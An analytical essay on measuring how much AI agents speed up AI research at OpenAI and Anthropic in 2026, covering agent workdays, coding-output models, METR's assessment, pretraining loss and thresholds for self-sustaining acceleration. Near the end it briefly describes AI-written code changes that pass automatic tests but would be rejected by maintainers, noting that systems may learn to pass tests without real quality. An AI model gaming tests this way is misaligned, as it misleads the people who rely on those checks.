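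Spending on compute has not slowed yet. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. This is consistent with the forecast, which does not expect a slowdown until about 2028, but the total includes the cost of serving users. A better test will come when a company's experimental compute grows much more slowly than the amount of research its AI systems do.

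## Measurements at AI companies that use AI as researchers

Even the fastest-growing AI companies have only about tripled their staff in a year, but AI agents can add research labour much faster. Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents worked fewer hours than the people in its research organisation. By mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). In October the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher, according to a second OpenAI report summarised in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

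If an agent's workday were worth as much as a researcher's, agents would have more than doubled OpenAI's research workforce in one summer. By comparison, the Soviet mathematicians who moved to the United States added about 1% to the American profession. AI agents are therefore the largest test so far of what extra research labour achieves, but the test is poorly controlled, because the companies were also hiring people and buying chips, the agents kept improving, and no comparable company went without agents.

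### What the agents do

Running time measures activity, not results. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described the 3.1 workdays as "research output", but an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end also adds a workday to the total.

OpenAI's estimates of how often agents complete the tasks that researchers give them are more informative.

| Time a person would need | Success rate, March 2026 | Success rate, October 2026 |
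|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate to agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference, when a finished model answers users.

Researchers who use agents also run more experiments. In August 2026, OpenAI recorded the most experiments per active experimenter since it began counting in January 2025, but it notes that its computing power had also grown significantly. According to OpenAI figures cited by Naam, experiments increased far less than agent activity.

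In August, OpenAI restricted where researchers could run its Astra model for security reasons. The computing power used for one type of training research on models of that class fell by 59% in a week, but increased work on other models offset about 85% of the fall. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, which suggests that they were short of chips rather than things to try. The figures do not show whether the replacement experiments were as valuable.

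OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%. If the remaining 60% could then do the whole team's work, agents would make each person about 1.7 times as productive. With 5.7 agent workdays per researcher, each agent workday would be worth roughly one hour of human work.

Such surveys are a weak basis for estimates. METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used to argue that its models were far from automating research, and criticised its small sample and how it framed its questions. In an earlier METR experiment, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The experiment used much weaker models, and the developers had little experience with them, but it shows that users can badly misjudge their own speed.

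Anthropic instead tracks the share of its AI research and development led by its own model, Claude. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this measure and two others. According to The Rundown AI, the share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The measure weights tasks by the time people would need for them and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

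If those tasks no longer took any human time, and people worked no faster on the rest, the same staff could do about 1.35 times as much. This estimate leaves out the time people spend supervising Claude and Claude's help with tasks that people still lead.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the figure implies about research.

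Kwa's simplest model treats research as a combination of coding and everything else, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. If coding took up a share b of researchers' time before AI, and AI has not helped with anything else, then:

increase in a researcher's output = (increase in code)^b

If coding had taken up half of researchers' time (b = 0.5), eight times the code would mean 2.8 times the output. But b is uncertain, and output would be 1.9 times as high if coding had taken up 30% of their time, or 4.3 times as high if it had taken up 70%.

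The estimated increase in output barely depends on how well coding can substitute for other work, staying between 2.75-fold and 3.07-fold over a wide range of assumptions. If coding is a poor substitute, researchers should spend less time on it as it gets faster. An eightfold rise in code would then mean that AI had made coding about 23 times as fast, freeing a lot of time for other tasks. If coding is a good substitute, researchers should do more of it, so a much smaller gain in speed would produce the same amount of code.

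Researchers also need computing power, so a company's overall progress speeds up less than its researchers do. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. The table shows the speed-up from AI if computing power stays the same. The second column adjusts for AI writing longer code to do the same job, using an uncertain estimate that the code is 1.83 times as long.

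| | All code counts equally | AI code is 1.83 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Useful code per person | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| Output per researcher | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Overall speed of research | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Even these figures may be too high. Researchers may now write more code because it has become more fun, or build tools they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as Kwa's example of a web page that shows how the tasks in a project depend on one another. On the other hand, the model leaves out any help AI may give with work other than coding. Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents have raised output per researcher about 2.5-fold, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

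The estimate does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's April 2026 statement that AI was "well short of" doubling its overall pace of progress. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling the overall pace would require researchers to produce about 3.5 times as much with the same computing power.

### How fast Anthropic's models improved

METR also looked at whether the models themselves were improving faster. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test results, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

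METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability into a single score. It estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

The acceleration was smaller, at 1.4 times, when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models might be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Google DeepMind's capability trend was still close to a straight line in October 2026, so the leading companies did not all speed up equally.

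METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, but stressed that this was very uncertain. If that is right, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is close to Kwa's estimate of 1.8, but the agreement is weak support for either figure, because Kwa's depends on a rough guess about coding time and METR's depends on judgement.

Outsiders cannot check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. Even people who had seen the evidence could interpret much of it in more than one way.

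Anthropic's own figures are similar. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the company said in August that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. METR calculated from a private version of the same document that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

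Another possible explanation is that Anthropic was late to adopt a method that had already sped up progress elsewhere. In a late 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of forum posts, nostalgebraist (2024) noted that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024. The company introduced reasoning models that year, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused the change. Anthropic's models began to improve faster by a similar amount only in late 2025, so the same method might have taken longer to speed up progress there.

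METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. But nostalgebraist had only public information, while METR had seen internal evidence. Future data could help distinguish the two explanations. If reasoning training caused the acceleration, progress should settle at its new pace, but if AIs doing research caused it, the pace should keep rising as those AIs improve.

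dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and suggested a third explanation, that scores jumped once when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models and then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. A one-time jump can make a trend look steeper than the underlying pace of research.

### The dispute over OpenAI's pretraining loss

Test scores reflect both stages of training, whereas pretraining loss reflects only the first, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the piece of text that actually comes next. With natural logarithms, a fall from 0.904 to 0.761 means the model's typical probability for the correct piece rises from 40% to 47%.

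In November 2026 OpenAI published this measure for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

This does not mean that researchers began to find ideas seven times as fast. gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that two delays ended at the same time. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements that it had not yet used in a major new model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model behind the turning point as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

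If researchers find five improvements a year but their company uses none of them for two years, the next model can include ten at once. The loss then falls sharply even though the ideas arrived at a steady rate. OpenAI's record fits this explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

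The acceleration looks much smaller when averaged over the delay. Between GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, loss fell by about 0.057 a year, which is 2.6 times the earlier rate rather than seven times. AI may still have contributed, because agents could have helped to solve the scaling problems or found some of the new methods. If loss fell mostly because OpenAI was catching up, the decline should slow once the company has used its backlog of ideas.

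The measurements are also uncertain. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text, and the figures may not correct for a change in how the company splits text into pieces. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so a model can have a higher loss per piece without being worse. The change could have hidden some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and made the early years look flatter than they were. It would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its method again.

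Lower loss also does not lead to a proportional gain in ability. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining but leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning. The figures below appear in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article. The scores are on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

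| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss, mainly because OpenAI had introduced reasoning training. In 2026, loss began to fall much faster, but capability scores did not accelerate to match. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. If so, two models with the same loss could differ greatly on hard problems.

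Anthropic published its own loss record in December. The figures are not comparable with OpenAI's, but they can show whether Anthropic's progress has accelerated. Loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. It then fell about twice as fast, reaching 0.225 by November in an unreleased model. Anthropic's released models had reached only 0.237.

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some of the most capable, with fewer than 10^26 basic calculations each, and often far fewer. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms and thinks a company could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 calculations in any single training run. This suggests that better methods do not always need enormous final training runs, although the runs could still have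 grown while staying below 10^26. Kaplan also considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for research, because experiments need so much of it.

### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Faster progress is not necessarily self-sustaining. Acceleration is self-sustaining if AI's improvements to AI research are enough to keep progress speeding up without more people or computing power. This requires each improvement in AI to add more research effort than is needed to offset the greater difficulty of the next one.

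Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort must rise by about 15% for every point gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index to keep progress at the same pace. They compare this with a case in which AI multiplies research effort fourfold while the index rises by 16 points. That is an increase of about 9% per point, since the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09. Because research gets harder, keeping pace over those 16 points would take 9.4 times the original effort, so progress would slow with only a fourfold increase.

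With the same people and computing power, progress would therefore slow to about 43% of its original pace if λ were 1. Without help from AI, it would slow to 11%. The table shows how the threshold works for a company that starts by gaining 16 points a year.

| Research effort that AI adds per point | Points gained after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 12 | 18 |
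| 9% | 12 | 19 | 31 |
| 15% | 16 | 32 | 80 |
| 20% | 27 | No finite answer | No finite answer |

At 20% per point, the formula gives infinite progress after about 18 months, so something the model leaves out would have to limit progress before then. At 9%, AI roughly doubles the progress a company makes in five years, but the pace still falls.

The threshold is uncertain because it depends on the return to research, r. If the threshold is 15% when r is 1, the 9% from AI would be enough with an r above about 1.6. Estimates of r that include every improvement in AI models, even those made after pretraining, are sometimes higher than 1.6, but some of them count gains from larger training runs as the work of researchers.

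The fourfold increase may also be too high. It is the median estimate by Anthropic's staff of how much AI raised their own output in March 2026. If labour counts for only 55% of research effort, as in Greenblatt's formula, four times the labour raises effort 2.1-fold, or about 5% per point.

Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code each person at Anthropic merged rose from 2.5 to eight times its earlier level. In the trend that dprkay uses, Anthropic's models gained about 29 points a year, or 14.5 in those six months. Even if research effort had grown in full proportion to code, AI would have added only about 8% to it per point. In Kwa's model, where coding is half of the work, the figure falls to about 4%, before allowing for the limited supply of chips.

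The acceleration METR found is compatible with both results. Anthropic kept expanding its staff and computing power, so AI could have sped up progress even if it could not sustain that progress alone. The line of capability scores also bends once and then stays fairly straight, whereas self-sustaining acceleration would keep bending it upwards.

More recent gains have made the threshold even harder to meet. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's index rose by about 16 points between Fable 5 in June 2026 and the company's strongest internal model in November. If the 15% threshold applies to Anthropic's version of the index, AI would have had to multiply research effort nearly tenfold over those months to meet it. The estimates of AI's effect on research at Anthropic and OpenAI are all far below that, even though they cover AI's whole contribution to date.

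This is fairly good evidence that the companies had not crossed the threshold by autumn 2026, unless r is well above 1. It is much weaker evidence about 2027. AI adds more once it can take over tasks from people, so the percentage per point could rise. Deliberate pauses will also make the trend harder to interpret. Anthropic has postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on safety, so a slower pace in early 2027 would not necessarily mean that ideas had become harder to find.

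### Whether AI supplies the ideas

A faster pace could come from a few conceptual advances or from many small improvements. Anthropic stated in April 2026 that AI's contribution was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". OpenAI's figures from September suggest the same. Its researchers increasingly used agents for technical help and for monitoring training runs, but very little of the text the agents wrote was high-level planning.

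The amount of text is a poor measure of importance, since a decision to abandon a project can be written in one sentence. But OpenAI also said that people still set its research priorities and decided which ideas to pursue. In interviews for its November report, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop".

The same interviews provide the most direct evidence that this is changing. When the researchers discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release around the start of September 2026, they credited those ideas to people. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November. One had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage. However, "helped to generate" could describe many kinds of contribution, and nobody outside the company can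 tell whether the insights were conceptual advances without a description of them.

Besides ideas, researchers need taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth testing. A reader of Kwa's post described this problem in product development, where AI let a team test more ideas at lower cost, but good ones turned up about as often as before.

Taste in choosing ideas matters more when each test costs more. Suppose that one idea in a hundred works, and a company wants ten that do. It must test about a thousand ideas, which costs $1,000 if each test costs $1, and $100 million if each test is a training experiment costing $100,000. Better taste that raised the success rate to one in ten would save $900 in the first case and $90 million in the second.

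Mathematics is close to the first case because checking a proof usually takes far less work than finding it. In October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, including formal versions of many of the proofs, which a computer can check step by step. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts after a sign error undermined an argument, and revised 14 others. A mistake in an informal proof can still get through, but mathematicians can find it without running an expensive experiment.

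AI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem shows that this kind of search can succeed on questions that had defeated mathematicians for generations. AI systems can therefore do much more than routine refinement when they have a clear target and a reliable way to recognise success. A solution is also a conceptual advance only if its methods make other results possible, which may take years to become clear. People had already posed the problem and recognised its importance, two of the hardest judgements in research.

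Even in software, a clear test does not capture everything people want from research. METR reports in its *Notes* that the people who maintain software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the projects' automatic tests. An AI system that learns from such tests may get better at passing them without learning what makes a change worth keeping.

Some AI research resembles mathematics in that results can be checked quickly. An agent can time a faster kernel in seconds and check that it still gives the right answers. But a new training method may show its value only in a large and expensive run, and a new research direction may look worse than the existing approach for years, as neural networks did before 2012. AI agents have so far had the least chance to show they can choose research directions, because such choices provide few quick successes to learn from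 and people still make most of them.
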